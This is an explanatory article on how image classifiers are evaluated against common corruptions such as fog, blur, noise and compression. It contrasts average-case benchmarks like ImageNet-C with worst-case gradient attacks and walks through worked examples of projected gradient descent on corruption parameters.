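# Worst-case and average-case robustness to image corruptions: attacking blur, noise and weather effects with gradients

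## What is the difference between average-case and worst-case robustness to image corruptions?

An image classifier is a program that names the object in a photograph, choosing from a fixed list of categories. Current classifiers are neural networks trained on large sets of labelled pictures. They make more mistakes when fog, motion blur, camera noise or heavy compression degrades the picture. A common corruption is an algorithmic imitation of such a degradation, which researchers apply to a clean photograph to compare a classifier's answers before and after.

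Robustness is how well a classifier withstands corruptions, and researchers measure it in two ways that can give very different results. Average-case robustness is accuracy averaged over corruptions drawn at random, without regard to the classifier. Worst-case robustness is accuracy when an attacker picks the most harmful corruption for each image from an allowed set. The attacker is usually a search procedure that a researcher runs to find out how far accuracy can fall, rather than a person with bad intentions.

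### ImageNet and ImageNet-C

Most of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from Flickr and other search engines. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the competition version that became the standard test. It has 1,000 categories (120 of them dog breeds), about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Each image has one correct label, which paid online workers confirmed by vote. A classifier's accuracy is the share of images for which its first answer matches the label, and its error rate is the remainder.

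Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, ran the validation images through 15 corruption algorithms and published the result as ImageNet-C. The algorithms fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause
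- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes of brightness
- digital: changes of contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each algorithm has five levels of severity, giving 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Where the corruption allows it, the details vary between images, so each foggy image has its own randomly generated fog pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so the "noise" images also have slight compression damage. They also supplied four extra corruption types for tuning models, which is why some later work, such as *SwordBench* (2026), counts 19 types.

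The files then stay fixed, so a classifier from 2019 and one from 2026 are tested on the same photograph with the same fog. That fog was generated without using either classifier.

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the score is meant to measure how well a classifier handles image damage it has not seen in training. Such training has become hard to avoid because, as Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C*, the huge web-scraped datasets behind many recent models already contain blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. The team tested 58 vision models on a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad categories and found that scores had levelled off, while scores on six deliberately artificial distortions they designed still varied widely between models. A recent model's high ImageNet-C score may therefore reflect exposure to these corruptions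 in training more than a general ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

### The mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others: fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. To put the 15 types on a comparable footing, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by the errors of a reference model, an older network called AlexNet. Let E be the error rate of classifier f on corruption type c at severity s. The corruption error (CE) for one type, and the mean corruption error (mCE) over all 15, are

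$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c^f$$

Both are usually given as percentages, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100% by definition. SqueezeNet, a small network, did worse, at 104.4%. ResNet-50, a widely used network that misclassifies 23.9% of clean images, scored 76.7%.

Because of the division, an mCE is not an error rate. Hendrycks and Dietterich also list AlexNet's average error for each type, and multiplying by it recovers ResNet-50's own error, to within rounding:

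| Corruption | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's average error (product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57% | about 32% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 66% | about 54% |
| Elastic | 64.6% | 85% | about 55% |
| Glass blur | 82.6% | 89% | about 74% |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 83% | about 77% |

Corruption error is a model's error rate divided by AlexNet's on the same corruption. ResNet-50 misclassifies almost the same number of images with fog as with elastic stretching, yet its corruption error is 66% for fog and 85% for elastic stretching, because AlexNet did so much worse with fog. Some researchers also report the average error without this division, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) does.

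A classifier's mCE can also fall because the classifier is more accurate overall. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative mCE, which first subtracts each model's error on clean images and so measures only the accuracy lost to corruption. ResNet-50 scored 105.0% on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet, so most of its apparent gain in robustness came from higher accuracy on clean images.

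### The two definitions

Behind the benchmark stands a general definition. Hendrycks and Dietterich call the following quantity corruption robustness:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

Here x is an image with correct label y, from a distribution D of labelled images, and c is a corruption from a set C. The definition takes the share of images that the classifier still gets right under a corruption and averages it over random draws of the corruption. The probability of each corruption approximates its frequency in the real world. The mCE is cruder because it gives all 15 types equal weight, however common each one is.

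A worst-case definition needs a statement of what the attacker may do. The perturbation set of an image x, written Sₓ, contains every image that the attack may produce from x. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (version 4, October 2023), build such sets out of corruptions. They write a corruption as a function A(x, δ), in which the latent variables δ are adjustable numbers such as the brightness of each snowflake, and they limit the size of δ to a distortion size ε:

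$$S_x = \{A(x,\delta) : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

Worst-case accuracy against that one attack is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\min_{x'\in S_x} \mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\right]$$

The term after "min" is 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. An image therefore counts as a success only if the classifier labels every member of the perturbation set correctly. Researchers usually can't check every member, so they search for a failure, most often with projected gradient descent, which adjusts δ step by step to increase the model's error.

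The place of the minimum matters. It stands inside the average over images, so the attacker may choose a different corruption for each one. Hendrycks and Dietterich, when they contrast their own measure with adversarial robustness, put the minimum outside:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

Taken literally, this formula describes an attacker who must find one change δ, within a budget b, and add it to every image. This attacker is much weaker than one who can choose a separate change for each image, which is what researchers nearly always mean by worst-case robustness. For any given set of corruptions, accuracy under separate choices is at most the accuracy under the worst shared choice, which is at most the average accuracy.

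### Lp attacks and adversarial training

The worst-case definition grew up around a simpler kind of attack, which changes pixels directly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work follows:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

L is the loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed change δ that raises the loss most on one image.

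In an Lp attack, a mathematical norm limits the total change to the image. Under the L∞ norm, no colour value may change by more than ε. With ε = 4/255, each value can move at most four steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which a person will hardly notice. The L2 norm limits the square root of the sum of squared changes, so an attack may alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. In the 2023 results of Kaufmann and colleagues, an L∞ attack at 4/255 reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 0.0%.

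The outer minimisation in the formula is adversarial training, in which the attack runs during training and the model learns from the images that have just fooled it. This improves robustness but lowers accuracy on clean images. A ResNet-50 with L∞ adversarial training at 8/255 kept 38.9% accuracy under the same attack, but reached only 54.5% on clean images.

Fog and snow fall outside these small Lp sets. Fog shifts nearly every pixel by far more than four steps, but a person can still name the object behind it. Mądry and colleagues described richer notions of visual similarity as an important direction for later research. Perturbation sets made from corruptions are one answer, since they limit the fog's settings but let individual pixels change a great deal.

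### An example with 20 fog patterns

Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 images, each under the same 20 fog patterns, and gets each image wrong under exactly one pattern. It fails on 100 of the 2,000 combinations of image and pattern, so its average accuracy is 95%. An attacker who may choose the pattern separately for each image can always pick the one that causes an error, so worst-case accuracy is 0%.

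Now suppose a second classifier fails on the same five images under every pattern and never fails on the other 95. Its average accuracy is also 95%, and so is its worst-case accuracy. An average-case benchmark gives the two classifiers the same score, although only the first classifier's failures depend on the fog pattern.

If the attacker in this example has to use one pattern for all images, the worst-case accuracy depends on how the failures are distributed across patterns. If the first classifier's 100 failures are spread evenly, five to a pattern, accuracy is 95% whichever pattern the attacker chooses. If they all occur on the same pattern, the attacker can reduce accuracy to 0% by choosing it.

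ImageNet-C contains one fog cloud per image at each severity. This is enough to estimate an average, because over 50,000 images the random choice of cloud contributes a standard error of at most about 0.2 percentage points. It is far too few to estimate the worst case reliably. In the example, one random pattern per image exposes the failure in only one image out of 20. Ten different patterns per image would expose it in about half of them, and a researcher who stopped there would report a worst-case accuracy of 50% when the true figure is 0%.

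Real classifiers lie somewhere between the two invented ones. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured the gap between average-case and worst-case accuracy for rotations and shifts, which are easier to enumerate than fog. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 24 pixels on images 299 pixels wide. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 75.96% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, and 63.39% after one random rotation and shift. Accuracy was 47.83% when they used the most harmful of ten random combinations for each image, and 31.42% when they used the most harmful of all 775 combinations on a fixed grid. Most images had only a few harmful grid points, but for a significant share of images, a fifth or more of the grid caused an error.

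At least for rotations and shifts, higher average-case accuracy was also poor evidence of higher worst-case accuracy. When Engstrom and colleagues added random rotations and shifts to the training images, accuracy under a random transformation rose from 63.39% to 68.60%, while accuracy under the worst transformation in the grid rose only from 31.42% to 32.90%.

### Three meanings of "worst"

People who write about corruptions use "worst" for three different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

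In the definition above, the worst instance means the fog in the perturbation set that most degrades this classifier's prediction on this image. Another classifier may classify the same foggy image correctly.

The worst type is the corruption on which a classifier scores lowest overall. It can be identified from the ordinary ImageNet-C results, without a search against the model, though the answer can depend on the metric. ResNet-50's worst type is glass blur by corruption error (89%), but impulse noise by plain error rate (about 77%, compared with about 74% for glass blur). Both metrics average over random instances of each type.

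The ImageNet-C severity scale goes up to level 5, and Hendrycks and Dietterich describe its range as running "from negligible to pulverizing". *SwordBench* leaves out level 5 because the degradation often obscures the object altogether. A test is worst-case if it searches for the most harmful version of a corruption, even one as weak as a light mist, so random fog at level 5 is still an average-case test, though a harder one.

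A single score can combine the average case and the worst case. UA2, the main score in version 4 of Kaufmann and colleagues, takes the worst instance that the attack finds within each of eight corruption types and then averages over the types. It uses the middle of three distortion sizes, at which the team ran a human study to check that the images kept their meaning. A stricter score would also let the attacker choose the corruption type for each image, and it would be equal to or lower than UA2.

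## How can a corruption be attacked with gradients?

Engstrom and colleagues could try every rotation and shift on their grid because three numbers describe each combination. A fog pattern can depend on thousands of numbers, which is far too many to try every combination. The search can instead use gradients to choose which way to change each number. The gradient of a quantity lists its slopes, one for each adjustable number. Each slope is the rate at which the quantity rises when that number increases slightly.

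Neural network software already computes gradients during training to work out how to change the model's parameters. An attack on a corruption keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the corruption's latent variables, such as the thickness of the fog at each point. It then moves those variables in the direction that raises the loss. This requires full access to the model, which Kaufmann and colleagues give the attacker in version 4 to make their attacks as strong as possible.

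### Fog on three pixels

For example, an image might have three pixels, with brightness (0.6, 0.4, 0.1) on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A classifier computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃ and is correct when the score is positive. For this image, the score is 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6. Fog adds between 0 and 0.3 to each pixel.

Uniform fog of thickness t changes the score by 2t − t − 2t = −t. The heaviest uniform fog leaves the score at 0.3, so the classifier is still correct.

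The gradient of the score with respect to the fog is (2, −1, −2). Fog on the first pixel helps the classifier, while fog on the other two harms it. The attacker therefore leaves the first pixel clear and puts as much fog as possible on the others:

| Fog added | Total fog | Score | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.6 | correct |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.9 | 0.3 | correct |
| (0, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.6 | −0.3 | wrong |

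The harmful fog is a third lighter in total than the harmless one.

Random fog rarely causes this error. Suppose the fog on pixel i is 0.3uᵢ, where the uᵢ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The classifier fails when u₂ ≥ 2u₁ + 2(1 − u₃). For a given u₂, the pairs (u₁, 1 − u₃) that satisfy this condition fill a right triangle with legs of length u₂/2, so the probability of failure is u₂²/8. The average of this probability over u₂ is 1/24. On this image, average-case accuracy is therefore about 96% and worst-case accuracy is 0%.

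With three pixels, random search could find the failure in a few dozen draws of fog, but it does much worse with realistic corruptions. Kaufmann and colleagues tried a randomised grid search with 1,000 attempts per image, and the mean accuracy over their eight attacks stayed at 74.1%, compared with 7.2% when they used gradients.

### From the loss back to the latent variables

In general, the attacked image is x' = A(x, δ), where the norm of the latent variables δ is at most the distortion size ε. Version 4 uses the L∞ norm for some corruptions and the L2 norm for others.

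The latent variables affect the loss ℓ only through the pixels of x'. The chain rule of calculus therefore gives the slope for one latent variable as a sum over pixels:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \delta_j} = \sum_i \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x'_i}\,\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial \delta_j}$$

Each product combines two slopes: how strongly the loss reacts to pixel i, and how strongly latent variable j changes that pixel. If δ_j is the brightness of a snowflake that covers 40 pixels, its slope is the sum of the effects on all 40. Brightening the flake may hide an important edge at one end and make the object clearer at the other, and the sum shows which effect is larger. The software works backwards from the loss through the classifier and then through A, so for most of the corruptions in version 4, each step takes about as much computation as a step of an ordinary pixel attack.

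In the three-pixel example, uniform fog has a single latent variable, its thickness. The chain rule adds the three pixel slopes to give the slope with respect to thickness, 2 − 1 − 2 = −1. The best attack is the heaviest uniform fog, and it fails. The attack succeeds when each pixel has its own variable. The choice of latent variables therefore determines which images the attack can reach.

Giving an attack more variables makes it stronger but not necessarily more realistic. If fog can take any value at each pixel, it may be absent at one pixel and dense at the next, and the attack then differs little from an Lp attack. Smoothing restores some realism. For their Blur attack, Kaufmann and colleagues apply a Gaussian filter, a weighted average over neighbouring points, to the grid of latent variables. The filter is part of A, so the gradient is computed through it. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric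 Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which describes a fog attack on classifiers of aerial and satellite images, instead smooths the fog mask after each update. This also keeps the fog soft, but it can undo part of what the gradient step gained.

### Projected gradient descent on the latent variables

A gradient is accurate only for small changes, because the slopes of a neural network shift as its input shifts. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many short steps and computes a new gradient at each one:

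1. Draw whatever will stay fixed, such as the positions of the snowflakes, and choose random starting values for δ within the limit.
2. Compute the corrupted image x' = A(x, δ) and clamp its pixels to the valid range.
3. Run the classifier on x' and compute the loss.
4. Use the chain rule to compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to δ.
5. Move δ in the direction that raises the loss. Under an L∞ limit, the usual step adds α · sign(g), which moves every variable by the same amount α, up or down. Under an L2 limit, it adds α · g/‖g‖₂, a step of length α along the gradient.
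6. If δ is now outside the limit, project it back to the nearest allowed point. For L∞, clip each variable to the range from −ε to ε. For L2, shrink δ to length ε.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 a set number of times, then test the classifier on the final image.

The name says "descent" because the method comes from minimisation problems, but here the loss goes up.

If A(x, δ) is x + δ, the procedure becomes the standard pixel attack. *DASH* (2026) gives this version in its background section, with a uniform random start, a sign step and a projection. *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of attacks for the PyTorch framework, also includes the earlier fast gradient sign method, which takes only one sign step, of size ε.

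To run PGD on the three-pixel image, we write the fog on each pixel as 0.15 + δ and limit δ to between −0.15 and 0.15, which gives the same range from 0 to 0.3. The search starts at δ = (0, 0, 0), where the score is 0.45, and uses a step size of 0.1. The loss rises when the score falls, so the signs of the loss gradient are (−, +, +). The first step gives fog of (0.05, 0.25, 0.25) and a score of −0.05, which is already an error. The second step would take δ to (−0.2, 0.2, 0.2), which is outside the limit, so projection returns it to (−0.15, 0.15, 0.15). This is the fog (0, 0.3, 0.3) found earlier.

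Because this classifier is linear, its slopes never change and PGD reaches the worst case. With a neural network, PGD may stop at a fog that is harmful but not the most harmful.

The settings differ a good deal between attacks. These are some that Kaufmann and colleagues used on ImageNet in version 4, at the middle distortion size:

| Attack | What δ controls | Limit on δ | Step size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
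| Pixel changes (L∞) | each colour value | L∞, 4/255 | 0.004 | 50 |
| Fog | parameters of the fog generator | L∞, 0.5 | 0.05 | 80 |
| Blur | amount of blur at each pixel | L∞, 0.3 | 0.03 | 40 |
| Snow | brightness of each flake | L2, 15 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Whirlpool | strength of each whirlpool | L2, 40 | 4.0 | 40 |

Kaufmann and colleagues chose the step sizes by trying many and keeping the most effective. A step that is too short leaves δ near its random start, and one that is too long makes it jump back and forth across the best value. Version 2 of their paper, written before Kaufmann joined the team, instead set the step size to ε/√steps for pixel, JPEG and elastic attacks, and to √(0.001/steps) for Fog, Snow and Gabor, which covers the image with a striped noise pattern. The step size for those last three did not depend on ε because the range of their latent variables did not depend on it.

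### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Worst-case accuracy depends only on whether the classifier is right or wrong. PGD cannot follow its gradient, which is zero nearly everywhere because a small change in the fog almost never turns a right answer into a wrong one. The attack therefore uses the gradient of a loss, usually the cross-entropy −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to a chosen label. The label can be chosen in two ways.

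An untargeted attack uses the correct label y and makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\delta_{\text{untargeted}} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \ell\big(f(A(x,\delta)),\,y\big)$$

A targeted attack picks a wrong label y′ and makes the loss on that label as small as possible:

$$\delta_{\text{targeted}} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \ell\big(f(A(x,\delta)),\,y'\big)$$

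In PGD, only step 5 changes: the targeted attack subtracts the gradient step instead of adding it.

Version 4 prints the formula with "argmin" but with the correct label y. Taken literally, the formula finds the fog that helps the classifier most. In the three-pixel example it would choose (0.3, 0, 0), which raises the score from 0.6 to 1.2. The "argmin" must be a mistake, since Kaufmann and colleagues report that accuracy falls as their attacks run for longer. A correct implementation would use "argmax" instead.

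In version 2, Kaufmann and colleagues used targeted attacks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They picked a random wrong label as the target for each image and ran the attack for 200 steps.

The untargeted attack lowers the score of the correct label and raises the score of each wrong label in proportion to the probability it already has. The prediction for a photograph of a husky will therefore tend to move towards a similar breed. A targeted attack with the randomly chosen label "espresso maker" has to raise that label's score above all others, which is usually much harder.

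The untargeted form matches worst-case accuracy more directly, because any error counts. A targeted attack with a single random label may miss another wrong label that is easier to reach, so it will often leave accuracy higher. A researcher could run it once for every wrong label and keep the most harmful result, but with 1,000 classes that means 999 attacks per image. The change of objective is one reason not to compare accuracies from version 2 directly with those from version 4.

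### What blocks the gradient in ordinary corruption code

Most corruption code was written to produce realistic pictures and had no need for gradients. YAMLE, a machine-learning software package, contains an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code that has all the usual obstacles to computing them.

**Random draws.** The fog function draws random numbers internally as it builds the cloud, so every call produces a new cloud and the attacker has no variable to adjust. Passing the random numbers in as inputs fixes this.

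The rest of the fog calculation is often smooth already. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which tests models on randomly corrupted driving scenes, computes a foggy image I′ from a clean image I as

$$I' = (1-\alpha)\,I + 255\,\alpha M$$

where M is a random pattern with values from 0 to 1 and α is a random opacity between 0.4 and 0.8. A fixed seed makes these draws repeatable, though it does not make them adjustable. But if M becomes an input, the slope of each pixel with respect to its own mask value is simply 255α, between 102 and 204. The fog attack in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* is built on a similar blend: it starts from a random mask and then treats the mask as the variable to optimise.

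An attack does not have to optimise every random value in a corruption. In version 4, the Snow attack places the flakes at random and optimises only their brightness, while the Polkadot attack draws the centres and colours of its circles at random and optimises their sizes. This keeps the problem simple, but it narrows the meaning of "worst case". The Snow attack searches for the worst brightness for one random arrangement of flakes, and a different arrangement might do more harm.

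The glass-blur and frost functions have no gradient with respect to pixel positions because they use only whole-number positions. Glass blur swaps each pixel with a neighbour a whole number of pixels away, and frost picks one of five frost pictures and cuts a piece from a random whole-number position. Interpolation allows fractional shifts, which do have a gradient. To shift a row of pixels by 0.3, the program gives each pixel 70% of its own value and 30% of its neighbour's. The gradient with respect to the shift is then the difference between the two values. The Elastic attack in version 4 does this in two dimensions.

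The positions of separate objects can also be treated as continuous. *Distracting Downpour* (2023), an attack on systems that estimate motion in video, uses a differentiable renderer to place snowflakes, rain streaks and fog clouds in a three-dimensional scene, so the attack can move the particles as well as recolour them. A choice among five frost pictures has no natural intermediate values, so the simplest approach is to fix the picture or run the attack once for each.

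**Thresholds and rounding.** The snow function sets every value of its random noise below a cut-off to zero, and the remaining values become the flakes. The slope is zero below the cut-off, so the gradient can brighten existing flakes but cannot create new ones. Rounding causes a similar problem because a rounded number stays constant and then jumps as its input changes. Glass blur converts pixels to whole numbers, and JPEG compression rounds the coefficients that describe each small block of the image.

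The remedy is a substitute with a usable slope. Writing ⌊u⌉ for the whole number nearest to u, one option is

$$r(u) = \lfloor u \rceil + (u - \lfloor u \rceil)^3$$

At u = 2.4, ordinary rounding gives 2 with a slope of 0, while r gives 2.064 with a slope of 0.48. The substitute still jumps halfway between whole numbers, but between jumps its slope gives the attack a direction to follow. Another common method is to round as usual when computing the image and treat the slope as 1 when computing the gradient. Either way, if the corruption being studied includes real rounding, the final test should use it, because an image that fools the classifier with the substitute may not fool it with real rounding.

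**Whole-number kernel sizes.** A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the grid of weights is the kernel. In the driving-scene tests, the motion-blur kernel is between 15 and 34 pixels long, always a whole number. Kaufmann and colleagues avoid the problem in version 4 by blurring the image once, with a fixed kernel, and mixing the result with the original. If bᵢ is the blurred value of pixel i, then

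$$x'_i = (1-\delta_i)\,x_i + \delta_i\, b_i$$

and the slope with respect to δᵢ is bᵢ − xᵢ. The amount of blur can now vary smoothly, and from place to place. The mixture is not quite the same as a shorter blur, though, since a faint sharp image remains visible through the blurred one. Another option is to fix a large kernel and vary the spread of its weights, which is a continuous number.

**External image libraries.** A copy of the helper code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, creates motion blur by calling the external program ImageMagick. YAMLE replaces that call with an explicit kernel, but still uses the libraries OpenCV, SciPy and scikit-image for filters and colour conversion, and PIL for JPEG compression. These libraries return an image without a record of the arithmetic, so the chain rule can't be applied through them. The packaged version, PyPI's *ImageNet-C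 Corruption Functions*, likewise accepts a plain array of numbers and a whole-number severity.

The usual remedy is to rewrite the operation in a framework such as PyTorch, which records each calculation. This is more tedious than difficult for filters and colour changes, which consist mostly of sums and products. Without a rewrite, an attacker could estimate each slope by changing one latent variable slightly and rerunning everything, but 1,000 variables would need 1,000 extra runs for every step.

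For image changes that have no formula to rewrite, Locus Lab (2020), a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed learning the perturbation set from examples. Its method trains a generative model, a network that produces images, to turn a clean image and a point in a limited latent space into a realistic variation of that image. PGD can then search the latent space as before. However, the generative model's quality limits the quality of the perturbation set. Kaufmann and colleagues chose explicit formulas for version 4 partly because attacks based on generative models are often hard to bound and can be unstable.

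### Why a small limit on δ can allow a large change in the image

The limit ε applies to the latent variables. How far the pixels move depends on what A does with them.

One variable may control many pixels. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose a latent variable brightens all of them equally, and the attack increases it by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change in δ has size 0.1, but the change in the image has an L2 size of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. A pixel attack that had an L2 limit of 0.1 and changed every value equally could change each by only 0.00026, less than a tenth of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

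A latent variable may also be measured in units other than brightness, such as distance. If an image consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel swaps black and white at every pixel. This is the largest possible change in pixel values, yet the picture still shows the same stripes.

An image can also be corrupted when δ = 0. In the PGD version of the three-pixel example, δ = 0 meant fog of 0.15 on every pixel. The Kaleidoscope attack in version 4 covers the image with randomly coloured polygons and then adjusts their colours within the limit, so the polygons remain even if the limit is zero.

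The severity of a corruption therefore cannot be judged from the size of ε, and values for different attacks are not comparable. Whirlpool with a limit of 40 is not necessarily 80 times as strong as Fog with a limit of 0.5. Within one attack, a larger ε permits everything that a smaller one does, so if the random draws stay fixed, the true worst-case accuracy cannot rise as ε grows.

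## How are fog, snow, blur, noise and compression each made differentiable?

ImageNet-C's corruptions vary from image to image where possible, but six of the 15 types (defocus blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression) always give the same result for a given image and severity level. Their average case and worst case are therefore the same, so an attack on them must add variables that the original corruption lacks. The other nine types draw random numbers, which an attack can replace with adjustable ones.

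In version 4, Kaufmann and colleagues use both approaches. They adapted their Fog, Snow, JPEG and Pixel attacks from common corruptions, changing how they generate each effect so that gradients can pass through. An attack can therefore produce quite different images from the corruption of the same name.

### Fog and the diamond-square algorithm

ImageNet-C draws its fog with the diamond-square algorithm, a method from computer graphics for making irregular surfaces. YAMLE's copy of the code fills a square map whose side must be a power of two, with 256 points as the default. The algorithm works from coarse to fine:

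1. Set a starting value at the corners of the map.
2. Give the centre of each square the average of its four corners, plus a random offset.
3. Give the midpoint of each side the average of the four nearest known points, plus a random offset.
4. Halve the spacing, shrink the range of the offsets, and repeat until every point has a value.

The map wraps around at its edges, so the four corners count as one point. Every other point receives one offset, for a total of 65,535 on the default map. Early offsets raise or lower the fog over large areas, and later ones add fine detail. ImageNet-C draws the offsets at random, and the severity level sets how thick the fog is and how quickly the offsets shrink.

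In version 2, by Kang, Sun and colleagues, the attack treats the values that the original algorithm samples at random as latent variables and sets them by gradient descent. Averaging and adding are smooth operations, so the chain rule applies without a substitute function.

A row of five points shows how the gradient reaches a coarse offset. The two end points stay at zero. The middle point gets offset d₁, and the points on either side of it get the average of their neighbours plus d₂ or d₃:

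$$h_2 = d_1, \qquad h_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}d_1 + d_2, \qquad h_3 = \tfrac{1}{2}d_1 + d_3$$

Suppose that extra fog at points 1, 2 and 3 changes the loss at rates of 4, −1 and 2. The slope for d₁ is ½ · 4 − 1 + ½ · 2 = 2, and the slopes for d₂ and d₃ are 4 and 2. All three are positive, so an attack with an L∞ limit of ε sets every offset to ε and produces fog of (1.5ε, ε, 1.5ε). The fog gets thicker at the middle point even though fog there lowers the loss, whereas a pixel attack would have thinned it.

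The range of the fine offsets determines how far the attack can depart from natural-looking fog. If the range falls to a third at each of the seven halvings, the last offsets are 1/2,187 as large as the first, and the attack can control little except the large fog banks. If all offsets have the same range, neighbouring points can differ sharply and the fog starts to resemble pixel noise. Version 4 limits the L∞ norm of the fog parameters to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

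### Perlin noise

Version 4 has a second cloud-like attack, called FBM after fractional Brownian motion, which has no counterpart in ImageNet-C. It overlays several layers of Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern that graphics programmers use for clouds and smoke.

To make one layer, the program lays a coarse grid over the image and places a small arrow, or gradient vector, at each grid corner. (These gradients belong to the noise pattern and have nothing to do with the gradient of the loss.) For a point inside a cell, it takes each of the four surrounding corners and computes the dot product of the corner's arrow with the displacement from that corner to the point. It then blends the four results, using weights that change smoothly across the cell:

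$$\mathrm{fade}(t) = 6t^5 - 15t^4 + 10t^3$$

Here t runs from 0 at one side of the cell to 1 at the other. At the centre, t is 0.5 in both directions and the fade function also gives 0.5, so the four corners have equal weight. If all four arrows have length 1 and point at the centre, each dot product is about 0.71, and so is the noise value. The value is about −0.71 if they all point away from the centre.

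The FBM attack optimises these arrows. The weights depend only on position, so the noise value is a weighted sum of the arrows' components and has a simple gradient. An 8 × 8 grid has 81 corners, so with two components per arrow, 162 numbers control a whole layer. The result is still Perlin noise whatever values these numbers take.

The layers have different scales. In a common arrangement, each layer has twice the frequency and half the strength of the one before:

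$$\mathrm{FBM}(x,y) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} 2^{-k} f(2^k x,\, 2^k y)$$

where f is a single layer of Perlin noise and K is the number of layers.

### FogFool

FogFool, the fog attack in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (April 2026), uses this formula with six layers. The Perlin noise supplies only the starting fog mask. FogFool then applies gradient steps directly to the mask, which has a separate value for every pixel and colour channel.

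The attack first whitens the mask C slightly and then blends it with the clean image x. At the default settings, the two blends combine to

$$x' = 0.6\,(0.8\,C + 0.2) + 0.4\,x = 0.48\,C + 0.12 + 0.4\,x$$

so the clean image contributes only 40% of the result. Each of the 20 steps computes the gradient with respect to C, adds it to the sum of the earlier gradients after rescaling, and moves every mask value by 1/255 according to the sign of the total. The program then clips the mask to the range from 0 to 1 and smooths it with a Gaussian filter.

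FogFool has no explicit distortion limit, and *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* describes the blending settings as an implicit control on strength. The step settings also impose a limit. Twenty steps of 1/255 can move a mask value by at most 20/255 from where smoothing alone would have left it, and clipping and smoothing cannot increase that distance. The optimised part of the distortion in the final image is therefore at most 0.48 × 20/255, or about 9.6/255.

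The smoothing is also mild, with a spread of 0.7 pixels per pass. Changes from the first step go through all 20 passes, which together are equivalent to a spread of about three pixels, but changes from the last step go through only one. In effect, FogFool puts random fog over the image and then adds a lightly smoothed pixel attack, with a limit more than twice the usual 4/255.

The tests used eight convolutional networks, from AlexNet to EfficientNet-B0, and two collections of overhead photographs. UC Merced has 21 types of land use, such as harbour and golf course, with 100 images of each. NWPU-RESISC45 is much larger, with 30,800 images in 44 categories after the removal of the "cloud" category. The success rate is the share of correctly classified images for which the attack changes the answer, or produces the chosen wrong answer in a targeted attack:

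| Average success rate | UC Merced | NWPU-RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, FogFool | 96.79% | 99.96% |
| Untargeted, PGD on pixels | 99.77% | 99.97% |
| Targeted, FogFool | 97.67% | 99.93% |
| Targeted, PGD on pixels | 97.99% | 99.79% |
| Transfer to five other models, FogFool | 51.58% | 83.74% |
| Transfer to five other models, best of seven pixel attacks | 50.60% | 76.25% |

Most of the white-box success comes from the optimisation. Under unoptimised fog of the same density, most models kept over 90% of their clean accuracy. On UC Merced, FogFool's targeted version succeeded slightly more often than its untargeted version. Every targeted success is also a misclassification, so the untargeted search must have missed some errors that the targeted search found.

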